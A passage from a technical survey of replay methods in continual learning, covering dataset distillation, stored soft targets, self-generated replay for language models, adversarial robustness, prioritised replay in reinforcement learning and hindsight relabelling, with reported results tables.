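| Split CIFAR-10 | 19% | 19% | 24% | 35% |

The advantage on Split MNIST is large, but with the best settings, each distillation on CIFAR-10 took 38 minutes on a GPU. Rosasco and colleagues also failed to distil useful images with a ResNet, and suspect the optimisation is too difficult for larger networks.

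The synthetic digits have thick strokes and look like typical members of their class. They probably leave out rare cases, because a single image has to lower the average loss over thousands. Suppose a rare type makes up 1% of a class and has a loss of 3. Removing that loss completely lowers the average by 0.03, whereas reducing the loss on the other 99% from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers it by 0.10. A few wrong labels would also have little effect on the average, so distillation may discard errors along with rare cases. Rosasco and colleagues distil each task separately, and they raise the untested concern that synthetic images of a shirt and a coat from different tasks might share features that blur the boundary between the classes.

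### Storing the old model's outputs

A label identifies an image as a 4, but a network's ten scores also contain how much the image resembles a 9. Training on the full output instead of a single label is known as training on soft targets. Dark Experience Replay (DER), from Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, stores these scores with each image and penalises any change in them:

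L = L_new + α · ‖z − h(x)‖²

Here z is the stored list of scores, h(x) is the network's current list and α sets the weight of the penalty. A variant, DER++, adds the ordinary loss on the true label of stored images. For a CIFAR-10 image, the scores need only about 40 bytes on top of 3,072. The final accuracies, without the task identity, were:

| Dataset and buffer | Replay with labels | DER | DER++ |
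|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-10, 200 images | 44.8% | 61.9% | 64.9% |
| Split CIFAR-10, 500 images | 57.7% | 70.5% | 72.7% |
| Split CIFAR-10, 5,120 images | 82.5% | 83.8% | 85.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 200 images | 8.5% | 11.9% | 11.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 5,120 images | 27.4% | 36.7% | 39.0% |

Memorisation of the stored images may explain why the gain on CIFAR-10 is largest when there are few of them. Suppose the network gave an image of a 4 scores of 3.0 for the digit 4 and 2.0 for 9 when the image was stored, and later gives it 6.0 and −1.0. The loss on the label is now almost zero, so ordinary replay corrects very little. The squared difference from the stored scores is still (3 − 6)² + (2 + 1)² = 18, and this penalty pulls the network back towards them. Buzzega and colleagues also found that new networks trained on the buffer alone did better with stored scores than with labels, especially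 when the buffer was small. When the task identity was given, DER did about as well as ordinary replay (91.4% against 91.2% with 200 CIFAR-10 images), so most of the benefit comes from telling apart classes from different tasks.

For an ambiguous image, soft targets are probably better to store than a label, which would train the network to be certain. However, soft targets also preserve the old network's errors. If the old network gave an image of a 4 a score of 3.0 for 9 and 2.0 for 4, DER trains the network to keep calling it a 9. Buzzega and colleagues added the true label in DER++ because scores stored just after a sudden change in the data can be badly biased.

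The situation reverses when the label is wrong. If an image of a 0 is labelled 1 and the network has not yet memorised that label, its stored scores still favour 0. DER would then preserve the right answer, while the extra term in DER++ would teach the wrong one. These are inferences from the two loss functions, because the experiments used standard datasets without added label errors. Which version is safer should depend on whether the old model or the labels are more reliable on hard examples.

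### Text that the model generates itself

A language model can generate text that resembles its training data, so it needs no replay buffer. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, freeze a copy of the model before new training and use the copy to generate text from scratch. While the model learns the new data, they also penalise divergence between its next-token probabilities and the frozen copy's on the generated text.

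In a small test, a model with 2 million parameters learned to add numbers, reverse digits, sort digits and add modulo 1,000, one task after another. It lost the earlier tasks completely without replay and forgot none of them with self-generated replay. In a larger test, a model with 205 million parameters learned mathematics after pretraining on general educational text. Replaying generated text was about as effective against forgetting as replaying its real pretraining text. Using each actual next token in the replay text as a hard target worked slightly less well than training on full next-token probabilities. For self-generated text the two objectives are equal on average, but single sampled tokens give a noisier signal.

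The difference between soft and hard targets was greater when the replay text came from elsewhere. Marek and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B to write Verilog, a language for designing chips. Training with soft targets, which match the old model's probabilities, almost eliminated the loss of accuracy on three multiple-choice tests, whether the replay text came from Llama or from the pretraining data of another model, OLMo 3. Hard targets on the OLMo text caused more forgetting than no replay, probably because the model had to learn unfamiliar text. Replay on Demand also did worse on Qwen models with substitute text and hard targets, so soft targets might have helped there.

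Replay stops working well when the model has no spare capacity. Language models can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so one with 6 million parameters can hold about 1.5 to 3 megabytes. Marek and colleagues pretrained such models on English and Spanish text, then trained them further on Spanish. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved its Spanish without losing English. One pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English, even with replay. Some models designed to be cheap to run have been trained on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, so this limit may matter in practice. But most of these experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters, so they do not show where the limit lies for large models.

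The tests measured average loss and broad accuracy, not what happened to rare or difficult knowledge. Sampling should favour common material. If a topic appears in one passage in a million, 10,000 generated passages have about a 1% chance of including it. Soft targets help with rare continuations of common text, because a word with a probability of 0.01 contributes to the target every time instead of once in a hundred samples, but they cannot protect a topic that never appears in the generated text. Since the goal is to keep the old outputs unchanged, any falsehoods in the generated text also become replay data.

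### Soft targets, hard targets and stored text

An October 2026 comparison separates the effect of the targets from that of the text. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Language Models Under Continual Learning via Condition-Anchored Distillation*, keep 64 prompts from each old task but not the answers. A frozen copy of the model writes new answers before each new task, and the model then learns to match the copy's probabilities on them. Their matched test used two small factual tasks and a model with 219 million parameters that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The soft and hard versions used exactly the same generated answers:

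| Replay | Final loss, both tasks | Rise in loss on first task | Final loss on second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated answers, soft targets | 0.237 | −0.006 | 0.314 |
| Generated answers, hard targets | 0.291 | 0.085 | 0.332 |
| Stored real answers, hard targets | 0.336 | 0.078 | 0.429 |

Soft targets gave the lower final loss in all three runs, which is good evidence that they help. The evidence that real answers do worst is much weaker, because it comes mostly from one run with a loss of 0.467. In the other two runs, real answers had losses of 0.280 and 0.262, almost the same as generated answers with hard targets (0.277 and 0.258).

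In a sequence of four tasks, the model forgot least with stored real text. The loss on old tasks rose by 0.38 with real text, 0.67 with soft targets and 0.89 with hard generated replay. With the tasks in reverse order, the rises were 0.07, 0.51 and 0.26. Soft targets still gave the lowest final loss in both orders because the model learned new tasks better with them, but the margins were much smaller than the variation between runs. Stored text never changes, whereas each frozen copy of the model can generate only what the model had retained when it was copied. If a model kept 95% of its facts in each of three rounds, about 86% would remain at the end.

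The clearest evidence about difficult material comes from grade-school mathematics. Li and colleagues trained two Qwen models on maths problems, then on summarisation and creative writing, replaying generated solutions to 64 of the problems. The table shows accuracy on the maths test and how often the answers used the required format:

| Model | Accuracy after maths training | Final accuracy, no replay | Final accuracy, generated replay | Correct format, no replay | Correct format, generated replay |
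|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 26.3% | 10.1% | 10.8% | 0.4% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 46.2% | 30.4% | 24.0% | 0.3% | 89.4% |

Replay preserved the answer format but not accuracy, and the larger model ended up worse at maths than it did without replay. Mistakes copied from the replayed solutions are a plausible cause. If the 64 problems were as hard as the test questions, the smaller model would have solved only about 17 of them, and the other 47 solutions would have taught it wrong arithmetic. An older run fits this explanation. In that run, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 75.8% of the problems after maths training. With generated replay it still solved 74.3% at the end, compared with 8.4% without it. But Li and colleagues warn that this result may not carry over to their current training setup.

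Checking generated answers against known correct ones before replaying them should remove many copied mistakes. Li and colleagues tested an existing method of this kind on eight varied tasks with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The method's average final score was 62.7, compared with 62.6 for replaying stored real examples, even though it could generate answers to every old training prompt. Replaying unchecked answers with soft targets scored 64.5, and training without replay scored 59.7. Scores varied by up to 2.5 points between runs, so the order of the three replay methods is uncertain.

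## Replay and adversarial robustness

The accuracies compared so far were measured on ordinary test inputs. A network can keep that accuracy and still lose its resistance to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network answers wrongly. The standard attack on images, projected gradient descent (PGD), computes how the loss depends on each pixel and changes the pixels in several small steps in the direction that raises the loss. It keeps each pixel within a fixed distance of its original value, commonly 8 out of 255 brightness levels.

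Adversarial training runs this attack during training and teaches the network the right labels for the altered images:

minimise over θ the average of max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} ℓ(x + δ, y; θ)

Here δ is the change to the image, ε is its maximum size and θ is the network's weights. The inner maximization finds the attack, and the outer minimization trains the network against it. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked test images that the network classifies correctly.

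### Networks forget robustness too

Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Continual Learning*, trained a network on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks, with a buffer of 2,000 images chosen by herding. With ordinary training, the network reached 67.2% accuracy on unmodified images, but only 1.0% under PGD and zero under AutoAttack, a stricter test that combines four attacks. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unmodified images to 60.4% but raised it to 36.8% under PGD and 16.7% under AutoAttack.

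Much of this protection disappears as training continues, an effect that *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning* (2024) compares to catastrophic forgetting. Cho, Lee and Kim (2025) measured it on CIFAR-10 in *Enhancing Robustness in Incremental Learning with Adversarial Training*. Between the end of a task and the end of the sequence, robust accuracy on that task fell by an average of 72 points without a buffer and 58 points with ordinary replay from a buffer of 2,000 images.

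Adversarial training also makes the network forget ordinary images faster. The table shows results on Split CIFAR-10, without the task identity, from Mi, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner*:

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| All data together, ordinary | 91.8% | 0.0% |
| All data together, adversarial | 79.3% | 50.9% |
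| No replay, adversarial | 19.3% | 15.7% |
| 200 stored images, ordinary | 48.8% | 0.3% |
| 200 stored images, adversarial | 28.2% | 17.9% |
| 5,120 stored images, adversarial | 61.9% | 27.3% |

Without replay, the network can still classify only the last two classes, and its robust accuracy is 15.7%. Replaying 200 stored images added only about two points, so nearly all of its robustness must still have come from the last task.

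Mi and colleagues give two reasons. One follows from the rule that training pushes down the score of each wrong class in proportion to its probability. Suppose the digit classifier is learning 2s and gives a clean image of a 2 a 0.01 probability of being a 0. An attack that raises this to 0.30 makes training push down the score for 0 thirty times as hard. Attacks on new images often raise the probabilities of old classes, so adversarial training damages those classes more than ordinary training does.

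The other reason is gradient obfuscation, in which the network's gradients become a poor guide for an attacker. This can happen around stored images when the network has memorised a small set of them. The attack then follows the wrong direction and misses changes that would have fooled the network. Adversarial training relies on the same attack, so the network trains on weak examples and learns less from them. Mi and colleagues compared the gradients with those of a robust network trained on all the data, and found that the directions agreed more closely when 5,120 images were stored than when 200 were.

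### Altering stored images to resemble new ones

Attacks can also serve ordinary accuracy. Retrospective Adversarial Replay, from Kumari, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective Adversarial Replay for Continual Learning*, uses one to create examples near the boundary between old and new classes. A small random buffer contains few such examples, so a rule that only selects among stored images has little to choose from. For each new batch, the method does the following:

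1. Take a trial step on the new batch alone, as maximally interfered retrieval does, to get temporary weights.
2. Draw ten stored images, either at random or with an existing rule.
3. Pair each one with the new image of a different class whose hidden-layer features are closest to its own under the temporary weights.
4. Change the stored image's pixels slightly, usually in two gradient steps, so that its features move toward its partner's. Keep its label.
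5. Go back to the original weights and train on the new batch, the stored images and the altered copies.
6. Update the buffer by reservoir sampling.

For example, while the digit classifier is learning 9s, a stored 4 might be altered so that it still looks like a 4 to a person but much like a 9 to the network, which is then trained to classify it as a 4.

Kumari and colleagues made a single pass over the data and measured accuracy on ordinary test images. As a control, they also altered the stored images at random within the same limits:

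| Benchmark | Stored images | Ordinary replay | Random changes | Changes toward a new image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-10 | 200 | 25.7% | 28.5% | 33.2% |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 500 | 31.9% | 38.3% | 40.4% |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 39.5% | not tested | 44.0% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 26.0% | 26.3% | 29.8% |

On CIFAR-10 the gain was largest with the smaller buffers, and forgetting also fell, from 51.3 to 37.6 points with a 200-image buffer. When maximally interfered retrieval chose the images in step 2, the method added 5.3 points with 200 images and nothing with 1,000. Part of the benefit comes from variety alone, since random changes in the control produced 6.4 of the 8.5 points gained with 500 images. Aiming the changes at a new image mattered much more with 200 images and on CIFAR-100.

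Blending pairs of stored images before altering them raised accuracy further when the buffer was very small, from 33.2% to 37.2% with 200 images. Blending without the targeted changes did not help (24.9%).

### Storing images that resist attack

Mi and colleagues start from the opposite preference and keep vulnerable images out of the buffer. They call the rule robustness-aware experience replay, and it needs almost no extra computation because adversarial training already runs the attack:

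1. Attack each new image in ten steps.
2. Count the steps at which the attack succeeds in fooling the network. A high count suggests that the image lies close to the boundary between classes, or on the wrong side of it.
3. Discard images with a count of five or more as candidates for storage.
4. Fill the buffer at random from the rest.

During training, the full method also adds the logarithm of each class's share of the training images to that class's score, along with an adjustable constant. If an old class has 25 stored images and a new one has 5,000, this lowers the old class's score by about 5.3 relative to the new one. The network then assigns old classes much less probability on new images, so training on those images pushes the old classes' scores down less. At test time, the network uses its scores without this adjustment.

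When Mi and colleagues added adversarial training, established selection rules did no better than random storage. With 200 stored images, robust accuracy on Split CIFAR-10 was 17.9% with random storage, 16.7% with gradient diversity (GSS) and 14.1% with ASER, which chooses stored images partly for their closeness to the new classes. The attacks may have little to do with this result. In tests by Kumari and colleagues, ASER also failed to beat random draws on ordinary accuracy with 200 images (24.2% against 25.7%), and GSS trailed random storage in small-buffer tests by Hacohen and Tuytelaars.

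The gain from storing resistant images is narrower than the headline results suggest. Mi and colleagues tested the parts separately, using a form of adversarial training called TRADES, which trains on the original images and also penalises differences between the outputs for original and altered ones. These are the results with 200 stored images:

| Variant | Ordinary accuracy, no task identity | Under PGD, no task identity | Under PGD, task identity given |
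|---|---|---|---|
| Random storage | 22.4% | 15.7% | 51.3% |
| Resistant images only | 18.2% | 15.5% | 59.5% |
| Score correction only | 37.9% | 18.6% | 53.6% |
| Both | 37.5% | 19.8% | 55.7% |
| Both, with correction for future classes | 43.3% | 19.9% | 59.4% |

The storage rule alone added eight points of robust accuracy when the network received the task identity. In the harder setting, where the network did not receive it, the storage rule alone added nothing, and most of the improvement came from the score correction. Adding the storage rule to the score correction gained another 1.2 points, less than the variation between runs.

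Excluding only the images that the attack fooled at all ten steps gave 59.9% with the task identity, as good as the stricter limit of five. Storing only images that the attack never fooled gave 56.9%. The benefit therefore seems to come from leaving out the most vulnerable images rather than from preferring the safest ones. Similarly, Goldilocks drops the slowest-learned images, and outlier removal drops images surrounded by images with other labels.

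The complete method also worked on a vision transformer, where it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 17.7% to 30.2%. On the original network, it raised accuracy under RayS, an attack that does not use gradients, from 7.6% to 17.5%, which is good evidence that the improvement doesn't come from hiding the gradients better. On Tiny ImageNet, however, robust accuracy rose only from 2.0% to 2.2% with 200 stored images.

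### Why both results can hold

Retrospective Adversarial Replay improves accuracy on ordinary images, while the method from Mi and colleagues mainly aims to resist attacks. Images near a decision boundary can improve ordinary accuracy but reduce robustness. When Bai and colleagues added boundary images to their herded buffer, ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 60.4% to 66.5%, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 16.7% to 10.9%. Accuracy under PGD stayed at about 37%, so testing with PGD alone would have missed the loss of robustness.

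Gradient obfuscation would explain the difference between the two attacks. A network with obfuscated gradients looks more robust under PGD than it is, while AutoAttack is less affected because it includes an attack that needs no gradients. Bai and colleagues did not examine the gradients, so this remains an inference. Their PGD test was also fairly weak, using seven steps where Mi and colleagues used twenty. On CIFAR-100, adding boundary images lowered all three accuracies, with ordinary accuracy falling from 46.7% to 38.1%, so these images do not reliably improve accuracy on ordinary inputs either.

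The effect on forgetting also depends on which images the attack changes. In their 2023 preprint, Mi and colleagues argue that altering only stored images should reduce forgetting, while altering new ones as well speeds it up. The gradient rule supports this. Altering a stored 0 to resemble a 2 makes training lower the score for 2 more strongly, which counters the usual bias toward new classes. Altering a new 2 to resemble a 0 makes training lower the score for 0 more strongly, which adds to that bias. Retrospective Adversarial Replay changes only old images, whereas full adversarial training changes both.

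Finally, the two methods act at different stages of replay. Kumari and colleagues store images at random and make them harder each time they are drawn, so each altered version is used for only one training step. A rule that stores boundary images keeps them in the buffer, where the network can memorise them. Kumari and colleagues did not test their networks against adversarial attacks, and Mi and colleagues did not try altering only the stored images.

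### Results from 2025 and 2026

Bai and colleagues had proposed a compromise called TABA, which keeps a herded buffer but blends boundary images from old and new classes in nearly equal parts. It reached 19.7% under AutoAttack, against 16.7% without blending. Cho and colleagues had to reimplement it, since no code was public, and could not reproduce the gain. Their own method, FLAIR, also stores typical images by herding and changes the training objective instead:

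- For new images, the loss covers only the new classes, as in the asymmetric loss.
- The network learns to match the previous network's scores for old classes on altered images.
- It also learns to keep the difference between its outputs for an original image and the altered version the same as in the previous network. This preserves how little the old network reacted to small changes.

On CIFAR-10 with 2,000 stored images and adversarial training throughout, the results were:

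| Method | Ordinary accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Change in robust accuracy on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replay | 52.0% | 23.9% | −58.0 |
| Asymmetric loss | 62.9% | 19.6% | −23.1 |
| Dark Experience Replay | 24.3% | 16.1% | −61.2 |
| Herding, matching old outputs (iCaRL) | 57.8% | 25.9% | −13.5 |
| TABA | 59.9% | 24.2% | −18.8 |
| FLAIR | 63.8% | 27.7% | −12.1 |
| FLAIR with stronger augmentation | 61.3% | 30.1% | −12.5 |

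Methods that do well on ordinary images do not necessarily do well when the model must also resist adversarial attacks. The asymmetric loss raised accuracy on ordinary images by 11 points but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by four, and Dark Experience Replay was worse than ordinary replay on both measures. Even the best result is far below what adversarial training achieves with all the data available.

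Attacks, like data, change over time. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) trains networks against one type of attack after another and finds that replaying the earlier attacks matters for staying robust to them. This kind of replay needs no stored hard examples, because the defender can run the old attacks again.

Two 2026 papers use attacks mainly to reduce forgetting. Honda (2026), in *Adversarial Pseudo-replay for Exemplar-free Class-incremental Learning*, stores no images and instead alters new images to stand in for old ones. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, trained Llama 3.2 3B on six text tasks and altered the numerical vectors that represent the input words. Adding these changes to replay raised the average score from 55.6 to 57.9 and lowered forgetting from 1.7 points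 to 1.3. The gain is notable because adversarial training usually lowers image networks' accuracy on unaltered images. But each task had only 200 test examples, so a two-point difference could be chance.

### Rare subgroups and changed conditions

Resistance to attack is only one kind of robustness. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) defines a group as a combination of a label and a causally unrelated attribute, such as horses photographed against the sky. Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any group. Suppose 95% of horses stand on grass and the rest are against the sky. If the network recognises 95% of the horses on grass but only 20% of those against the sky, its average accuracy on horses is 91% and its worst-group accuracy is 20%.

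A random buffer with 20 horses has a 36% chance of holding none of the second kind. Storing horses with a high loss would probably keep more of them, so hard examples seem most likely to help with rare groups. The comparisons of storage rules described earlier reported average accuracy, not accuracy on rare groups. The nearest evidence comes from Kozal and colleagues, who found that images with high memorisation scores were lost with a small buffer but didn't check whether those images formed recognisable groups.

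Learning in sequence can also create misleading features that would not exist in the full dataset. A network trained only on 0s and 1s can separate them by checking for a closed loop, which stops working when 6s and 9s arrive. *Continual Feature Selection* (2022) calls these local spurious features and shows that they can have a significant effect in standard continual learning tests. Replay should help, but a random buffer should help as much as a buffer of hard examples.

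Evidence on changed conditions, such as a new camera or bad weather, is just as thin. The drift experiments by Ashrafee and colleagues compared ways of responding to a change, but did not compare buffers of hard examples with buffers of random ones. It is still unclear whether hard examples make a network more or less reliable under conditions it has not trained on.

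## Replaying failures in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the buffer holds the agent's own attempts, usually cut into transitions. Each transition records a state, the action the agent took, the reward it received and the next state. A stored image keeps its label whatever the network does later, but a correctly recorded transition can still go out of date, because an earlier version of the agent chose the action. For example, a maze agent may walk into one dead end hundreds of times early in training. Those records stay accurate, but they describe a corridor that the improved agent no longer enters.

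The training target can go out of date too. Many agents learn Q(s, a), an estimate of the total future reward after taking action a in state s. They compare it with the reward r plus the value of the best action in the next state s′, discounted by a factor γ:

δ = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

This difference is the temporal-difference error. The first two terms act as the label, but the network computes most of that label itself, so the error on an old transition can change even if the network's estimate for that transition has not.

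### Prioritised experience replay

Most programs that use Lin's experience replay draw stored transitions uniformly. In *Prioritized Experience Replay*, Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015) draw transitions with large prediction errors more often. Their motivating example is a corridor of n states where, in each state, one of two actions ends the attempt. Only the far end gives a reward, so random choices reach it on average once in 2ⁿ attempts, or once in 1,024 with ten states. The buffer fills with near-identical failures, and the transition most worth replaying is the rare success. The method can favor surprising successes as well as surprising failures, because the error is large whenever a result is much better or worse than predicted.

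The probability of drawing transition i is

P(i) = p_i^α / Σ_k p_k^α, where p_i = |δ_i| + ε

The small constant ε ensures that every transition can be replayed, and α sets how strongly sampling favors high-priority transitions, with α = 0 giving uniform sampling. New transitions enter with the highest priority, and the program updates a transition's priority only when it replays that transition.

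Prioritising memories by error biases what the agent learns. Suppose a bet pays 10 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, so its true value is 1. With α = 1 and up-to-date priorities, the agent replays the wins disproportionately often, and its estimate settles at 2.5. More generally, Pan, Mei and colleagues (2020) prove in *Understanding and Mitigating the Limitations of Prioritized Experience Replay* that prioritising by error while minimising the squared error is equivalent to drawing uniformly and minimising the cubed error.

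To correct the bias, Schaul and colleagues multiply each update by an importance weight,

w_i = (1 / (N · P(i)))^β

where N is the number of stored transitions, and then divide all the weights by the largest. Here are four transitions with α = 0.5, ignoring ε:

| Size of error | Chance of being drawn | Weight with β = 0.4 | Weight with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 55.6% | 0.40 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 27.8% | 0.53 | 0.2 |
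| 0.04 | 11.1% | 0.76 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 5.6% | 1 | 1 |

With β = 1, the agent replays the top transition ten times as often as the bottom one, but each replay gets a tenth of the weight, so the bias disappears. The agent still takes many small steps on a surprising transition and recomputes the gradient each time, which is safer in a deep network than taking one large step. Schaul and colleagues raise β to 1 over the course of training because they expect a small bias to matter mainly near the end.

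On 49 Atari games, prioritising raised a standard agent's median score from 48% to 106% of the human level and improved the score on 41 of them. With a stronger agent on 57 games, the median rose from 111% to 128%. These results concern how fast an agent learns a single game from a buffer of its last million transitions, so they do not show whether prioritising protects what the agent learned on earlier games.

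### Large errors with nothing to teach

If a reward is partly random, the error stays large even when the agent knows the average well. Schaul and colleagues foresaw this and tried prioritising transitions by how much their error had changed since their last replay. This did no better, but their games had almost no randomness. In *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a highly random task, a choice between five options whose rewards all average 2 but vary by different amounts. Prioritising by error replayed the most variable options too often and the steady ones too rarely.

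Their remedy divides what the agent could still learn by the noise:

priority = ½ log(1 + E / A)

E is the squared distance between estimate and target, plus the disagreement among ten copies of the value estimate. A is the variance that the copies agree is in the rewards themselves. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that the copies agree with each other:

| Transition | E | A | Size of error | New priority |
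|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady reward, value known | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Steady reward, estimate off by 1 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 2.31 |
| Random reward, value known | 4 | 4 | 2.0 | 0.35 |
| Random reward, estimate off by 1 | 5 | 4 | 2.2 | 0.41 |

Ranking by error puts both random rewards ahead of the steady reward that the agent estimates wrongly, while the new priority puts the steady reward first. Reducible loss has the same aim, but it subtracts instead of dividing. On 57 Atari games, averaged over three runs, the new priority gave a higher median score than prioritising by error in an otherwise identical agent.

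Prioritised replay can also distort learning for reasons other than noise. *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization* (Panahi, Patterson and colleagues, 2024) tested several versions of it on a chain of 50 states with a reward only at the end. When the agent stored a separate value for each state in a table, all the versions estimated the values faster than uniform replay. When a neural network estimated the values, the simplest version got worse before it got better. Panahi and colleagues think this version replays the rewarded transition so often that the network also raises its estimates for nearby states. Those estimates are used in the targets for other states, so the overestimate spreads.

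One version of prioritised replay ranks experiences by a learned estimate of their average error, which filters out random rewards. It was more robust to noise, but neither it nor any other prioritised version consistently beat uniform replay on four small control tasks, with 100 runs per method.

Outdated priorities may contribute, but the evidence conflicts. Pan and colleagues found that an agent learning to drive a car out of a valley did much better when the program refreshed every stored priority after each update, not just the replayed ones. Panahi and colleagues refreshed the priorities every ten steps on the same task and still saw no gain over uniform replay. Pan and colleagues deliberately used a very small network, in which each update changes many other estimates, so outdated priorities probably did more harm there.

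Pan and colleagues describe another limit of prioritising by error that matters for small buffers. In a curve-fitting test, the method had a clear advantage with plenty of data, but much of that advantage disappeared with only 400 training examples. The method needs examples spread over the whole problem to find where the model is wrong.

### Keeping experience from earlier tasks

Prioritised replay chooses among transitions that are already stored. Isele and Cosgun (2018), in *Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning*, compared rules for deciding what to keep. A simulated car learned to cross five kinds of road intersection in turn, with 10,000 transitions of training on each. Besides a short buffer of recent experience, it had a limited long-term store, which they filled in four ways:

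- **Surprise** keeps the transitions with the largest temporal-difference error.
- **Reward** keeps those followed by the largest total reward or penalty.
- **Distribution matching** gives each transition a random number and keeps the highest, which is a form of reservoir sampling.
- **Coverage** discards transitions that have many close neighbours in the store.

The car forgot earlier intersections badly when the store held surprising or high-reward transitions, but not when transitions were chosen by distribution matching or coverage. Distribution matching did slightly better than coverage. Isele and Cosgun argue that surprising experience is what the agent has not yet learned, so replaying it helps the agent improve but is a poor way to preserve what it already knows. A store of the least surprising transitions also did badly, as expected if the store needs to represent everything the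 agent did.

Distribution matching was also best when an agent moved between rooms in a simple grid, and when a network learned handwritten digits two at a time. But selecting examples by surprise worked fairly well on the digits, possibly because a digit's label is fixed, while the error on a driving transition depends on value estimates that keep changing.

In one case, storing experiences for coverage helped the car retain its skill at right turns better than random storage did. The car had trained on right turns for 2,000 steps and then on a six-lane crossing for 25,000, so random storage would leave right turns only about 7% of the slots. The difference would matter if the briefly practised task were the important one.

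Uniform storage also worked in larger environments. In *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, Rolnick and colleagues cycled an agent through three tasks in simulated 3D worlds, training it on equal amounts of new and replayed experience. Their method, CLEAR, deals with out-of-date attempts in two ways. It weights each replayed action by the ratio of its probability now to its probability when the agent took it, up to a cap. An action that the agent chose 50% of the time and would now choose 5% of the time gets a weight of 0.1. CLEAR also penalises the agent for moving away from its stored action probabilities and value estimates, a technique called behavioural cloning.

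The table shows the average score over the whole of training:

| Training | Exploring | Collecting objects | Keys and doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each task | 29.2 | 8.8 | 19.9 |
| In sequence, no replay | 18.0 | 5.0 | 10.9 |
| CLEAR, half replay | 31.4 | 8.0 | 18.1 |
| CLEAR without cloning | 28.7 | 7.8 | 16.6 |
| CLEAR, a quarter replay | 30.3 | 7.8 | 17.9 |
| CLEAR, only replay | 31.1 | 7.5 | 13.4 |

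Replay alone recovered most of the lost performance, and cloning added a little more. Training only on replayed experience prevented forgetting but slowed new learning. When Rolnick and colleagues inserted a fourth task late in the sequence, an agent trained this way learned it less well than when the task came early, because the late task made up a smaller share of the buffer. When half the training experience was new, the timing made no difference.

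Like Dark Experience Replay, behavioural cloning probably preserves the old model's mistakes, though Rolnick and colleagues expect this effect to fade as better attempts fill the buffer.

### Changing the goal so that a failure counts

Many tasks give a reward only for complete success, so a weak agent may collect thousands of failures and learn almost nothing from them. Hindsight relabelling, which Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, stores a failed attempt a second time with its goal changed to one that it did reach. If a robot arm should push a block to the left edge of a table but pushes it to the middle, the attempt is also stored as a successful example of pushing a block to the middle.

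Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Failures as Successes*, apply this to language models that must follow instructions with several constraints. Their method, Hindsight Instruction Replay, does the following for each instruction:

1. The model writes six answers. Program rules check constraints such as length, and another language model judges constraints such as style.
2. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it meets every constraint and 0 otherwise.
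3. Each failed answer gets a score, F = entropy + λ · (share of constraints met). The method adds up the entropy over the answer's tokens.
4. The method takes the two answers with the highest scores, deletes the constraints they missed from their instructions, and gives them a reward of 1.
5. The model trains on the six original answers and the two relabelled ones.

The weight λ starts at 2 and grows by 5% per step, reaching about 263 after 100 steps. An answer of 300 tokens with an average entropy of 0.3 per token has an entropy score of 90. So long, uncertain answers score highest at first, regardless of how much they got right, and the answers that came closest to complete success score highest later.

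Zhang and colleagues trained three small models on 16,000 instructions. On IFBench, one of their seven tests, the share of instructions that the models followed completely was:

| Training | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.8% | 26.2% | 29.9% |
| Reward only for complete success | 25.3% | 31.1% | 34.1% |
| Reward for the share of constraints met | 26.6% | 31.6% | 36.9% |
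| Relabelling random failures | 28.2% | 33.7% | 38.8% |
| Hindsight Instruction Replay | 30.4% | 35.8% | 40.5% |

About half the gain over the partial reward came from relabelling alone, and the rest came from choosing which failures to use. This choice helped on nearly every test, though random selection scored higher for one model on one test. Scores on general reasoning tests changed by −2.4 to +2.8 points, with no consistent direction. The method relabels answers in the same step that the model writes them, so they don't go out of date. The experiments do not measure forgetting.

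Relabelling could also teach a model to do things the instruction doesn't ask for. Suppose an instruction asks for two paragraphs entirely in capitals, and the answer has two paragraphs in capitals except for three lowercase letters. The method deletes the rule about capitals and rewards the answer, which teaches the model to write in capitals when nobody asked. Tests that only check whether an answer meets the stated constraints would miss this. The same answer gets zero reward under the original instruction, but that doesn't correct the problem, because the original instruction did ask for capitals.

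The judge's mistakes also matter more after relabelling. Suppose an answer misses two constraints, and the judge wrongly passes each of them 10% of the time, independently. Without relabelling, the answer earns an undeserved reward only if the judge makes both mistakes, which happens 1% of the time. But the judge makes exactly one mistake 18% of the time. If the method then selects the answer, the rewritten instruction keeps the constraint that the judge wrongly passed, and the model gets a reward for breaking it.

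Randomness causes a different error in games and robotics. If a button opens door A half the time and door B otherwise, relabelling stores each press as an attempt to open whichever door opened. The button always works in the relabelled records for door A, so an agent that learned only from these would learn to treat the button as a reliable way to open that door.

### Hard problems in language-model training

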